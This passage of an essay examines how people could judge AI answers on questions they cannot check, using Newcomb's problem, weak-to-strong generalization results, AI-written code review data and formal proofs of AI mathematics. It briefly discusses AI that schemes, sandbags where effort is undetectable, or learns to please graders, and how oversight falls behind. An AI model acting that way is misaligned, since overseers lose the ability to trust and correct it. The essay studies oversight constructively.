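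When experts are split, researchers can't run the comparison. If AI help persuaded most workers to take one box in Newcomb's problem, nobody could say whether the help had worked. Researchers could still look for signs that it had failed, for instance by having two AIs debate the problem and then swap sides. If the same AI won both times, the judges were probably responding to its skill as a debater. But if the same side won both times, that side might be right, or the judges might share a bias towards it.

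Many practical questions contain both kinds of difficulty. The council considering a flood barrier can learn about rivers from a hydrologist, but it may also have to decide how much to spend now to protect people who will live in the town a hundred years from now. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much weight those people should get. Decomposition can show the council that the recommendation depends on this question, though it can't settle it. Otherwise, the AI's answer to the question might appear only as one number in a table of costs in a 300-page report.

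## Trusting an AI because of how it does on checkable tasks

A town council that can't judge an AI's report on a flood barrier could instead check whether the AI has been right before. If its earlier flood forecasts came true and its cost estimates matched the final bills, the council has some reason to believe the report without following every argument in it. According to the second half of premise 4, this kind of trust doesn't carry over to questions that nobody can check.

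### Judging the answer or its source

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines an answer, from process-focused evaluation, which examines the system or method that produced it. To evaluate a string theory textbook, an output-focused reviewer would read it and try to follow the physics, while a process-focused reviewer would look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and ask whether other physicists had checked their work.

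Most judgements of an answer depend on both the answer itself and what we know about whoever gave it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective asks a murder suspect, Bob, what he was doing on the night of the murder, and Bob tells a detailed, consistent story. The detective believes him partly because of the story and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent one so good.

How much the story should convince the detective depends on how capable she thinks Bob is. Suppose an innocent man would tell a story like this 90% of the time, and a guilty man could manage it 10% of the time. If she started out 50% confident that Bob was innocent, she should now be 90% confident. But if Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent such a story as easily as remember one, so she would learn nothing from it and should stay at 50%.

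The same reasoning applies to an AI's argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the AI could write an equally convincing argument for taking both boxes, the reader shouldn't be much persuaded by either argument. As AIs become better at arguing, people will therefore have to rely more on what they know about the AI.

Researchers might learn from an AI's internal activity whether it is doing its best. Carlsmith suggests that if they could see what the AI was trying to do, they might have strong evidence that it was doing its best, even if they couldn't evaluate the result. That would help a great deal against deception but less with contested questions, because philosophers who take one box in Newcomb's problem and those who take two are presumably all doing their best.

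### From easier problems to harder ones

The other source of evidence is how the AI behaves on tasks that people can check. Carlsmith imagines people who can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train an AI only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, its skill has carried over to harder problems once, which is some evidence that the skill will carry over again to level 3.

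Nobody can confirm the last step directly, because anyone who could grade the AI's level 3 answers wouldn't need the inference. The step could fail even without deceit. During training, an AI might learn to give the correct answer, or it might learn to give the answer the grader will accept. At levels 1 and 2, the grader knows what is correct, so these answers are the same and the AI would pass the test either way. At level 3, the grader doesn't know, so the two can differ. Carlsmith also says that the method doesn't work on schemers.

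Even on questions with known answers, skill carries over less well as the difference in difficulty grows. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), researchers trained and tested models from several families on six sets of questions, each sorted into ten levels of difficulty. The wider the gap between the training level and the test level, the less the training helped. This was true in both directions, so training on hard questions was also a poor way to prepare for easy ones.

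That result favours small steps, but it is hard to say what a small step towards philosophy would be. The researchers estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates how hard a question is by which test-takers get it right. The method cannot rate Newcomb's problem, because nobody can say which test-takers got it right. The problem may also differ from a physics problem in kind, not only in difficulty.

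### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. No such AI existed yet, so they used a weak AI in place of the people and had it supervise a stronger one. Later researchers have mostly kept their procedure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out in three steps. First, researchers train a small model on correct answers. Second, they have the small model answer new questions, and train a large model on those answers, including the mistakes. Third, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done without the small model's mistakes.

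The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% with perfect teaching and 75% with the small model as its teacher, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. If the large model copied the small model's mistakes exactly, it would also score 60%, and the PGR would be zero.

Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Rewarding GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse when GPT-4 had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer. That is discouraging because this task is the most similar, of those they tried, to judging an answer without clear criteria. They described their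 methods as proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in real systems.

A student model can outperform the teacher model whose labels it learns from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that starts at 60% could reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. It explores complementary knowledge as an explanation, meaning that each model has learned things the other hasn't. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but misjudges phrases like "not bad at all". A large model trained on its labels can already interpret such phrases. It needs the labels mainly to identify the task, and can then ignore the small model's occasional mistakes.

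Another result, noted in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), fits this explanation. Burns and colleagues got the effect even when they kept the strong model's internal representations fixed and trained only a simple read-out of them, so the strong model must already have contained the information.

Whether this would work for philosophy depends on what a strong model would learn from the labels. Suppose philosophers label thousands of arguments as good or bad and share an unnoticed bias. A model trained on human writing could match their labels by identifying good arguments or by predicting which arguments philosophers like. Its training data probably contains a lot of evidence about what philosophers like, and the second rule fits the labels better because it also predicts the philosophers' mistakes. A small model's mistakes about film reviews are stranger than these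 and perhaps harder to imitate, so the experiments may make human supervision look more promising than it is.

Results since 2023 are mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers questions that differ from those the weak models trained on, which is closer to what would happen if people supervised an AI on unfamiliar problems. The table gives results for two pairs of models sorting texts into categories.

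| | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 68.2% | 66.3% |
| Strong student, basic method | 68.6% | 67.7% |
| Strong student, best method | 71.1% | 70.2% |
| Strong model with correct answers | 72.2% | 70.8% |
| PGR, basic method | 11% | 30% |
| PGR, best method | 75% | 86% |

The best method used three weak teachers and recovered most of the performance gap, though the gap was only about four points. Another method with three teachers left both students worse than a single teacher, with performance gap recovered (PGR) values of −29% and −43%. The researchers could tell which method helped and which did harm because they had the correct answers. On a contested question, nobody would have the numbers needed to calculate PGR, so they wouldn't know whether their method had helped or done harm.

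In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a strong model improved more when its teacher was about the same size than when the teacher was much smaller, but larger students also made better use of weak teaching. If both results hold for human teachers, people's labels will become less useful as the gap in ability between AIs and people grows, while the AIs will become better at learning from them. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

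### Philosophical competence by default

Perhaps philosophy needs no special method, because any AI that becomes intelligent enough will also be good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog supports this by analogy with human evolution. People evolved to be intelligent because intelligence helped them survive and reproduce, and they became able to do philosophy as a side effect, though there was never any selection for getting Newcomb's problem right. Training AIs on mathematics, science and code might have the same side effect.

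The analogy depends on people having gained a fair amount of philosophical knowledge. Most philosophers believe people have, but can't easily show it. Bentham's Bulldog also raises the more specific doubt that reasoning might only make someone's beliefs more consistent. An AI that started out certain that animal suffering doesn't matter could reason flawlessly for years and arrive at a perfectly consistent ethics in which animal suffering still doesn't matter. He says he could see things going either way.

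Starting points also matter because an AI that feels nothing might be unable to see why pain is bad, or might misunderstand what consciousness is. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs will probably pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. He suggests that if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking.

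Carlsmith is fairly confident that sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to do philosophy well, by which he means philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. A superintelligence would presumably know what humans would endorse, as it would know other facts about them. He worries more about whether it would reason in the ways they would endorse. An AI could know exactly where people would draw the line between persuasion and manipulation and still not apply that distinction when it talks to them.

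Good performance on checkable tasks would show that an AI was intelligent, which would support trusting it if intelligence also brought competence at tasks people can't check. It wouldn't show whether the AI's starting points were right, or whether it was using its full ability on questions where nobody could detect a lack of effort. Carlsmith thinks that if developers train AIs on precise measures until their abilities transfer to everything else, they may have to build much more powerful systems first, which would increase the danger of scheming.

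### Choosing rules of belief by their results

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, proposes using checkable tasks to choose which AI to trust on questions whose answers can't be verified. Bentham's Bulldog, who calls this arguably the most promising plan, describes it as follows. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One AI might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. They might also differ in how they balance simplicity against fit with the data, or how they extend lessons from experience to matters beyond it. Developers then test all the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the unverifiable questions to whichever does best.

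The plan is attractive because it replaces an argument about how to think with a competition, which would expose some bad habits that also affect philosophy. An AI that neglected scale, for example, would forecast poorly how many people a disease will kill, and developers would have a good reason not to ask it about ethics.

This kind of trust assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on uncheckable ones, and Bentham's Bulldog admits they might not. In physics, a preference for simple theories has often worked well. One of the simplest moral theories is that people should always do whatever produces the most pleasure. Many philosophers reject it because it would allow treating a few people terribly to benefit many. They think the intuition about those few people should outweigh the theory's simplicity, and no forecasting competition could show whether they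 are right.

Two sets of rules could also do equally well on checkable tasks. An AI that would take one box in Newcomb's problem and an AI that would take both could prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, even about which players leave with more money. If the AIs differ only in what they think makes a choice rational, even a million checkable questions might not distinguish them, and the developers would have to pick one for some other reason. Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of several of the best AIs. This would guard against the quirks of any one set of rules, but developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each view.

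The plan looks better for questions whose factual answers arrive too late to help. Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate long-range forecasting by grading shorter forecasts, or long-range ones whose dates have passed. They can likewise check arguments for an AI's safety in settings where a mistake would do little harm. These substitutes are imperfect, but they test the same sort of judgement. He thinks people never get this kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. They can find out whether philosophers later came to agree, but the agreement might be mistaken.

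### When differently trained AIs agree

Bentham's Bulldog would also compare AIs built by quite different methods, as he would compare several ladders. He would trust the AIs where they agree, since mistakes made independently should differ.

Agreement between AIs is good evidence that their answer is right if the AIs are independent. If five independent AIs are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and all give the same answer, the odds that they are right are 0.7⁵ to 0.3⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the answer is almost 99% likely to be correct.

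Now suppose that on half of the questions, the AIs all repeat whichever view was more common in the text they learned from, and that this view is also right 70% of the time. On the other half they reason independently, as before. The chance that all five agree on the right answer is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or about 43%. The chance that all five agree on the wrong answer is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, or about 15%. When they all agree, they are right only about 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a single AI.

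Adding more AIs doesn't help. With twenty, the figure falls to 70%, because twenty AIs that reasoned separately would almost never all agree. So if all twenty agree, they have almost certainly repeated a common source.

The amount of overlap is unknown but unlikely to be small, because different companies train their models on much of the same internet text and often adjust them with ratings from people with many of the same tastes. Bentham's Bulldog's reply about pain makes this problem worse. If AIs get their moral intuitions from human writing, then treating each AI's agreement that pain is bad as separate evidence largely means counting the same human views several times.

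Researchers can count how often two AIs make the same mistake on questions with known answers, and could give less weight to AIs that often do. But two AIs could make different mistakes in chemistry and still share a bias in ethics. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs all reached a conclusion that few people had ever defended, since they couldn't simply have absorbed it from human writing. Even then, a flaw common to their training might explain the agreement.

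In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, one reader proposed a less ambitious test. People would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with human reasoning that the models hadn't seen. Each model would only have to find the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous, even if it reached a different answer. This seems easier to achieve than agreement, and avoiding disaster may matter most when a decision is hard to undo. Someone replied that all the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would test for this because nobody has thought of those problems yet.

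### Is philosophy so different from science?

All of these proposals carry something over from checkable subjects to philosophy, so it matters how similar those subjects are to it. Dai thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. He adds that the two fields' methods don't look very similar on the surface, so he is suspicious of the idea that the same AI techniques will happen to work equally well for both.

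*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives a simple model of what might be missing. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they hear gradually changes how they do both. An AI might learn to evaluate fairly well from examples. But there are few examples of people proposing important new philosophical ideas, and the gradual changes happen inside people's heads, so training data can't record them. Dai grants that an AI that only searched for high-scoring arguments might work, but he sees no way to be confident that it would.

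Carlsmith mentions the idea of training an AI to imitate a trusted expert so closely that people can trust it as they would trust her. This idea faces the same difficulty, because the expert's published papers contain the arguments she kept but leave out most of what led her to abandon the others.

Dai also compares philosophy to a machine that is allowed to change its answer. The machine may eventually settle permanently on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether it has done so yet. A proof usually ends an argument in mathematics, but a philosopher can always raise another objection, so a trainer who wants to reward the final answer doesn't know when to do it.

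*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an essay from April 2026, presents the opposite view. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. The essay quotes him calling philosophy "neither queen nor handmaid of the sciences". He thinks philosophers make progress much as other researchers do, through small contributions from thousands of people, some brilliant and some mediocre.

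One reason for optimism is that an AI that has mastered the methods of science should be able to do philosophy, if the two fields' methods overlap heavily. Another is that many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once, if progress comes in small steps and doesn't depend on rare geniuses. The essay concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

A commenter on Dai's side asked why, if philosophy is just another science, its understanding of its own methods lags so far behind. Mathematicians have logic and set theory, which describe fairly precisely what a proof is. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from evidence that favours simpler explanations. Both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing close to them. Williamson's supporters could answer, correctly, that biologists made great progress without any formal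 theory of biology, but biologists had experiments to correct them.

Other commenters disagreed about whether the difference is one of kind or degree. One suggested that physicists can usually take their basic concepts as settled and start calculating, whereas philosophers have to question their concepts while using them. Another replied that every science has to understand the world through concepts, so the difference could only be one of degree.

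Even if Williamson is right about all of this, the case for trust may not be much stronger. Skill in one science doesn't automatically carry over to another, and an excellent mathematician may be a poor field biologist. Williamson also seems to place philosophy near a part of science that is itself hard to check. The essay illustrates his view with the suggestion that theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. But Carlsmith notes that physicists find it harder to settle theoretical debates when the theories make no testable predictions. An AI could use the same methods in philosophy and theoretical physics, and people could struggle in both fields to tell whether it had used them well.

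### Whether AIs trained on checkable tasks reason better about philosophy

If skill does carry over, AIs that have become much better at mathematics and programming should also have become better at philosophy. There is little direct evidence on this, but OpenAI's o1 model gave an early hint in 2024. It learned to reason at length largely on problems with clear right answers. It was far better than its predecessor at mathematics, but in OpenAI's own comparison it did no better at personal writing, and perhaps slightly worse. This evidence is now old, and it concerns personal writing rather than philosophy. The comparison also relied on people's preferences, so it measured which answers people liked rather than how good the answers were.

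Bentham's Bulldog places current models below PhD students and professional philosophers but above most undergraduates. If he is right, they have improved a great deal in a few years. But he offers this as an impression, and it doesn't show what caused the improvement, since the models have also read more philosophy and had more training on human ratings.

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are a less encouraging example. They managed the engineering, which they could check by running it, but showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue. We would expect this result if training on checkable tasks mostly improves the checkable parts of the work. But there were only a few runs, and people also find it difficult to know when to abandon an idea.

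A better experiment would be to train a copy of a model further on only mathematics and code, then have philosophers grade arguments from the original and the copy without knowing which model wrote them. They could count invalid steps, shifts in the meaning of a word and missed objections. Philosophers can agree fairly well on these faults even when they disagree about the answer, as they do on Newcomb's problem.

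The history of philosophy could supply a harder test. Before 1963, a common view was that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then described a man called Smith who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone thinks he knew it. Researchers could train an AI only on older texts, ask it what is wrong with the common view, and see whether it finds a case like this. It might fail just because there is so little older text to train on, in which case they could use objections from recent papers that the AI hasn't read. Success would show that an AI can find an objection that philosophers accept once they see it. That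 would be impressive, but it wouldn't show how well the AI does on questions where philosophers have seen the objections and still disagree.

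## How fast answers arrive and how fast judgement can grow

Gettier's objection is about three pages long, and philosophers have discussed it for more than sixty years. An AI might produce hundreds of objections in an afternoon. According to premise 5, AI answers arrive faster than human judgement can improve. If so, people who could eventually learn to judge the answers would have to act on them before they had learned how.

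### Too many answers, or answers too hard to follow

People can fall behind AI systems because there are more answers than anyone has time to read, or because even a single answer is too hard for anyone to follow.

Suppose an AI writes a thousand undergraduate essays on Newcomb's problem. Any philosophy lecturer could mark one of them, so a university could mark them all by hiring enough lecturers. If the AI instead wrote one paper on string theory that no physicist could follow, hiring more physicists wouldn't help much. They would have to become better physicists first, which takes years.

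The number of AI answers can quickly exceed what people can review, even if people get better at reviewing. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 answers this year, which is as many as people can review. If the number of answers doubles every year and review capacity grows by 10% a year, people will be able to review only 1,100 of the 2,000 answers produced next year.

| Years from now | Answers | Answers people can review | Share reviewed |
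|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,210 | 30% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,331 | 17% |

Spare reviewing capacity only delays the problem. If people started with ten times the capacity they needed, they would still fall behind in less than four years.

These rates are invented. People also don't have to read every answer, since they can read the most important ones first, or a random sample. If reviewers in the third year read 1,331 answers chosen at random and found mistakes in 10% of them, they could estimate that about 667 of the 6,669 unread answers contained mistakes. That might be enough to decide whether to go on using the AI. But they wouldn't know which unread answers were wrong, and they would find only the kinds of mistake they can recognise.

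### Code that fewer people read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. A person still supervises this work and approves the result. In mathematics, an OpenAI manager claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list of problems had missed. By August 2026, a newer OpenAI model had solved ten problems that had been open for at least ten years (Quartz, 2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous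 conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Philosophy has no comparable milestones, partly because philosophers would disagree about which problems an AI had solved.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that human review is falling behind. They studied 2,135 open-source software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. In these projects, a programmer proposes a code change by submitting a pull request, and other people can comment on individual lines before anyone accepts the change. The researchers compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with October 2025 to June 2026.

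Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%. At least 17% of pull requests in the last quarter showed traces of AI use. The share that used AI is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

Review comments did not keep up with the growth in code. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left about 1.4 per thousand lines on changes with traces of AI use and 1.8 on the others. With three times as much code and a bit more than a third as many comments per line, the total number of comments stayed roughly the same. The two figures cover different groups of programmers, so the match is only approximate, but we would expect something like it if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more code.

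Other results are less worrying. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, but this difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. Review fell most clearly for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half of their pull requests to under 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

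Comments per line may also have fallen for reasons other than reduced attention. AI systems may write longer code for the same job, or make fewer of the small mistakes that reviewers used to point out. The number of people submitting changes to these projects also roughly quadrupled, and some of them can presumably review code, so review capacity may have grown much faster than 10% a year. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right.

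Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff now have little choice but to have one copy of a model read what another has written, and that people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These three may not be typical of their thousands of colleagues, and Selsam was writing a statement about AI risk, so he had a reason to choose a worrying example. But their remarks fit the data from open-source projects, and they describe work inside the companies, which that data doesn't cover.

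Relying on AI may even make people worse judges. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't much faster. Premise 5 assumes that human judgement is at least improving, which is too optimistic for some skills if this effect is common.

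Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. That is plausible for software, where most changes are simple, but mathematics already has both problems.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Nearly all were written by a model it had not yet released. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

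Peer review normally takes far less time than the research, but checking the OpenAI manuscripts could easily take longer than writing them. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions from an earlier test of AI on ten research-level problems, and that some proofs that looked credible at first were soon in doubt.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ about who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores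 y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, according to Infobae, and has said that some results without formal proofs could be flawed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without formal proofs.

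OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (about 2%) within a day or so. The error rate is unknown, because nobody had carefully checked all the others. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians have a harder time judging how far to trust the model on a result they haven't checked.

Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Part of the difficulty is bad writing, which OpenAI says it will work on, and clearer writing might make an impenetrable proof readable, though still long. But some of the mathematics may be hard however well someone explains it. One manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said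 this result had made his own work simpler. But he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can deal with both problems, at least partly, by having a computer check the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a language for formal proofs. It is about 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

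The communities around Lean and Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed, among other things, that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem Alpöge had proved was really the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. They also ran several independent proof checkers in case one had a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that they checked an exported copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

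A formal proof settles whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, and people don't have to understand it or trust the AI that wrote it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. Alpöge doesn't claim to understand it fully either. Mathematicians can still be confident that the hypothesis is true. This is a strong counterexample to premise 5 in any field where people can write the question and the answer formally, because a proof checker can keep up with answers that are too long to read and too hard to follow.

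Even with a formal proof, people still have to do several things, such as checking that the formal statement means what it should. This check was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. It would be harder for a theorem about a new kind of object that an AI had defined.

The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. OpenAI published a written solution and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Studying the paper would therefore not have shown readers how the certified proof works.

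A proof checker also doesn't test whether a result is new or important. In 2025, GPT-5 was said to have solved ten problems. The solutions were correct, but other people had already published them.

Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to persuade each other that a result is correct. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The physicists want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Convincing five people can take much longer than running a proof checker on a formal proof hundreds of times as long.

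A philosopher could use Lean, a proof checker, to formalize the argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. One premise would be that the rational choice is the one with the best average result, given the predictor's record. Lean would verify the proof in seconds. It would also verify a proof that the player should take both boxes, from the premise that only the effects of the choice count. People would still have to decide between the premises, and Lean would not make that faster.

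### Whether AI will leave philosophy further behind

Mathematics may be where we should expect AI to advance fastest. Dai argued in 2019, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, that AI could speed up technology more than philosophy, and gave two main reasons. There is more market demand for technical ability than for philosophical ability, so developers will probably spend more on improving it. Technology also has ground truth, because experiments, simulations and finished products show whether an idea works. Developers can therefore push AI systems hard on technical tasks without much danger of the results going badly wrong. If they pushed equally hard on philosophy, they might get results that only sounded right.

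Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was then writing a newsletter about the field, replied that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Dai needed to show that AI would make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. Shah argued that people have long spent more on technology than on philosophy, and that AI developers who do the same are continuing the status quo.

Shah thought the gap might even shrink. Animals can manage a little technology but no philosophy. He took this to suggest that humans are only just capable of philosophy, and that AI may have more room to improve on them there. He also pointed out that a lot of philosophical writing is freely available for training, whereas much of technology depends on slow experiments. Dai answered that there is far more scientific writing, and that scientists also have experiments. Neither was very sure. Shah called his intuitions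 about the gap "extremely fragile and probably wrong", and Dai granted that AIs might become good at philosophy for the same unknown reason that humans did.

Suppose that without AI, technology advances three steps a year and philosophy one, and that AI makes both ten times faster. When any particular technology arrives, philosophy will have got exactly as far as it would have without AI, so in that sense AI hasn't made anything worse. Dai expects AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, while Shah thinks it could speed up philosophy more.

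But in the example AIs do most of the new philosophy, and the people who have to decide whether to believe it still think at their old speed. Premise 5 compares AI answers with human judgement, so it could be true even if Shah is right about the gap. Dai made a similar point in the same discussion when he asked how anybody would know whether AIs that appeared to be helping with philosophy were really helping or leading people astray.

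Developments since 2019 fit Dai's second reason fairly well, because some of the most impressive recent results are in mathematics, where a proof checker can score the answers. They don't refute Shah, because nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at philosophy. A further question is whether philosophy that lags behind technology is a danger of its own.

### What slower progress would buy

If people are falling behind, they could try to slow AI down, which helps a lot when the problem is the number of answers. If answers doubled every two years instead of every year, the share that people could review would take about seven years to fall to 17%, not three. A short pause does much less. If the share had fallen to 17% and the number of answers then stayed the same for a year while review capacity grew by 10%, the share would rise to only 18%. If people used that year to get better at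 reviewing and doubled their capacity, they could review 33%.

When the problem is difficulty, the benefit of extra time depends on how long people need to learn. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), has spoken of "an extra year or two". That would be useful in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it won't consider an award until at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the proof. It apparently thinks mathematicians can learn a lot about a proof in that time. In two years, researchers could also run many of the missing experiments on assisted judging and on whether skill carries over from checkable tasks.

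Philosophers have been arguing about Newcomb's problem in print since 1969, and another two years probably wouldn't settle it. Dai thinks it fairly likely that people will need at least a hundred years to solve the philosophical problems that matter for the long-term future. For planning purposes, he doesn't consider this very different from the thousands or millions of years that some people imagine for a "long reflection". AI could fit a century of philosophy into two years by making it fifty times faster, but people would then have to judge fifty times as much philosophy a year, much of it from AIs, without the extra time that was supposed to help them learn to judge it.

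Dai's figure of a hundred years is a guess, and it may be the wrong target. Another commenter asked whether people might only need to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, which could be much easier than solving them completely. Dai agreed there is a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it. The time needed also depends on the decision. A company deciding which ways of influencing a user are acceptable doesn't need a complete theory of ethics, and may be able to correct its policy later.

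### Testing whether people understand the work

AI companies could let development go only as fast as their staff can understand it, instead of choosing a speed in advance. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for this purpose. An independent auditor picks and studies a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The auditor then questions the people responsible, at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

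At least one person on the team has to be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers generally don't know. If the team fails, it has to show that it understands the work before the company can release anything that depends on it. Repeated failures have more serious consequences.

Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a team whose system runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader explains the design well, but when the auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the system leaves it out. When the team checks the code, they find that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so it could select an unfinished run as the best. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened,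 and the team fails the audit.

Auditors don't have to examine everything. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a quarter of projects would fail an audit. Each audit then has a 75% chance of choosing a project that passes. The chance that 17 audits in a row find no failures is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.75%, so the auditors have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% of projects would fail, 17 audits have about a 58% chance of finding a failure, and the auditors would need 90 to reach 99%.

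The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently and that auditors recognise every failure. If they noticed only half of the failures, the chance of finding at least one with 17 audits would drop from 99% to about 90%. After finding one, the company would have reason to look harder at the other projects, but it wouldn't know which of them would fail.

No AI company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. Companies in a race would also be tempted to weaken the rules.

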